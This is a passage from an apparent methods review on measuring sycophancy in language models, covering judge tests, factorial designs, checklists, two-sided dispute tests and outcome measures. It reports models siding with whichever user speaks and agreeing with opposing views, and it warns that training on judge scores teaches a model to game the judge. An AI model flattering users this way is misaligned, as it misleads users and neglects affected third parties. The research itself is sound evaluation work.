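Two tests help the judge decide how serious a failure is. In the deletion test, the judge finds the sentence that most favours the user and considers whether the recommendation would change without it. In the strip test, the judge removes the warm words and considers whether the reply still addresses the user.

The two scores can move in opposite directions. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the failure rates were:

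| Instructions to the model | Failed on substance | Failed to acknowledge the user properly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Prioritise accuracy | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Prioritise accuracy, with proportionate warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% |

On a test that scored only sycophancy, the second set of instructions would rank first, even though the model had become cold. The third set did well, but the researchers had adjusted it against their own ten rules, so its result may not carry over to other tests.

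On data set aside for testing, the judge's agreement with human labels was 0.63 for substance and 0.66 for acknowledgement, about the same as agreement between people in a separate sample. The absolute failure rates are less informative, because Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two versions of each scenario and, when DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash failed only one, kept that one. This makes the test harder and is particularly unfair to that model, one of the eight they evaluated. They advise against training on the judge's scores, since a model would learn to follow the judge's interpretation of the rules.

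Checklists need testing too. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) compares human and model answers to each item, revises the checklist and measures agreement again. Disagreement is often a sign of a badly worded question, but a researcher who keeps revising until everyone agrees may end up with only the easy questions.

Separate groups can check conduct, rate how much they like the reply and rate its warmth, so that one person's overall impression can't colour all three scores. The group checking conduct still reads the reply's tone, though, and may be influenced by it. The factorial design can detect that influence because the warm and blunt honest replies give identical advice and should get identical checklist answers. If 98% of checkers say the warm version gives credit and only 90% say so of the blunt one, tone accounts for the difference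 of eight percentage points on that item. Distractor replies and an expert's count of errors, as in the experiments by Hosking and colleagues, can reveal the same kind of bias.

Researchers can also remove the tone by having someone restate each reply in plain language, such as "Advises the user to call it a team effort and change the subject", and showing raters only the restatement. Comparing these ratings with ratings of the original replies would show how much the wording mattered.

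Plain restatement works badly when wording is part of the norm. It could drop the "probably" from an honest answer about a bus or the "I'm sorry" that admits a mistake. It also needs a careful writer. In the essays that Abdulhai and colleagues studied, general revisions by language models used 40 to 60% fewer pronouns and considerably more emotional words. Even a model's neutral prose has its own style, so somebody should check each restatement against the original.

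### The same dispute from each side

All these methods require someone to decide what good conduct is. Giving a model each party's account of the same dispute partly avoids this, because judging both parties to be in the right is inconsistent, whoever was at fault.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, used 1,000 conflicts from r/AmITheAsshole, each in two versions. The model could reply only that the writer was or wasn't in the wrong, with no explanation, so tone could not confound the verdict. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both parties in 82.3% of disputes through the API but 43.0% on the public website. ChatGPT, however, cleared both parties 24.2 percentage points more often on the website than through the API.

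A model can clear both parties to a dispute without flattering either. If it cleared 90% of writers at random, it would clear both sides in 81% of disputes. Some disputes are also nobody's fault, but the two permitted answers don't include that verdict. A third version told by an outsider, like the one Li, Menon and colleagues used, would help to separate leniency from siding with the user.

Two people's accounts of the same event may contain different facts. In one example, a 15-year-old complains that their mother went for drinks at a sports bar without making dinner. The mother describes it as a "much-needed night" with coworkers. A sensible person who heard only one account might side with whoever gave it. Experimenters could reduce this problem by including the same facts in both versions and changing only who is speaking.

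Researchers can also distinguish sycophancy from a stable opinion by testing a model with users on each side of a question. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed 90% of the time with users who said books were better than movies and disagreed about as often with users who said the reverse, which shows a stable preference for books. But it agreed both with users who preferred cats and with users who preferred dogs, which suggests sycophancy.

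### What happens after the exchange

A reply can pass every check and still not help if the user ignores it. In *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, a review of models' verbal habits, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) treat pleasantness, accuracy and willingness to repair a conflict as distinct outcomes. In the credit example, an experimenter could measure what users learn by asking them afterwards what they owe the colleague, what they decide by having them choose between two draft emails, or what they do by reading the email they write.

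People can be equally satisfied with their essays even when the positions the essays take differ. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. Those who relied heavily on a language model were about as satisfied with their essays as people who had no model, but the share of their essays that took no side was 68.9% higher. But people chose how heavily to use the model, so those with weaker opinions may have relied on it more. Randomly assigning the type of help would rule out this explanation.

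Averages can also hide an effect. Sun and Wang measured attitudes to driverless cars before and after each conversation and found no reliable average change. But in their pretest, 45% of people favoured the cars and 40% opposed them. If a chatbot that agreed with everyone moved supporters up by half a point and opponents down by half a point, the average would rise by only 0.025 points. An experimenter should measure movement relative to each person's starting opinion. (In this study, most people in fact moved little or not at all.)

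A study also has to account for the person outside the conversation. A simple way is to check whether the reply mentions that person's point of view, as Cheng and colleagues did with an LLM whose labels two experts checked. A better way is to look at what the user does next, as in their experiment where participants wrote to the other party. Researchers could go further by showing the user's email to people in the colleague's position and asking whether it gives them credit. These people would never see the chatbot's reply, so its style couldn't directly affect their answers.

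Outcomes, like ratings, must be judged against a standard. An apology is a good outcome only if the user did something wrong, so the study should include users who are in the right, to detect a chatbot that makes everyone apologise. Outcomes also depend on the chatbot's tone, as well as its conduct. *Social Sycophancy* cites earlier research in which people were more likely to take polite advice, so the warm honest reply might help the colleague more than the blunt one. That benefit is worth keeping, and a study that removed differences in tone would miss it.

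### Choosing a design and reporting it

| Question | Design | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Do raters respond to manner, conduct or both? | Factorial crossing | The sizes of the effects depend on how strongly the versions differ |
| How much does a feature affect a reward model or LLM judge? | Double rewriting, with a paraphrase as baseline | The rewriter may change the advice |
| Do two versions differ only as intended? | Blind validation by several people | It tends to remove borderline cases |
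| Does a reply meet a stated norm? | Checklist, with separate groups of raters | Tone can still influence the answers |
| Would people judge the advice differently without its wording? | Style-neutral paraphrase | It can't test norms about tone |
| Does a model side with whoever is speaking? | The same dispute from each side and from an outsider | The tellings may contain different facts |
| Does the reply lead people to act well? | Outcome measures, including the other party | It doesn't separate manner from conduct by itself |

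No design replaces a clear account of what the researchers tested. The name of a model isn't enough, as the DeepSeek results show. According to Wu and colleagues, the company Xiaomi replaced one of its models in September 2026 without changing the name that programmers use to reach it. A study of manner and conduct should report at least:

1. the norm, the community it comes from and who decided which replies meet it;
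2. the full text of every version, how the researchers produced it, and how many pairs they rejected and why;
3. the average rating of every combination of manner and conduct, with margins of error;
4. how people who gave no preference ratings judged the manner and conduct of each version;
5. the length of each version and the effect of a plain paraphrase;
6. who the raters were, what instructions they had and how well they agreed on each item;
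7. at least one outcome besides liking, including the effect on anyone the norm protects;
8. the model's exact version, its instructions, the dates of testing and whether the researchers used the API or the public website.
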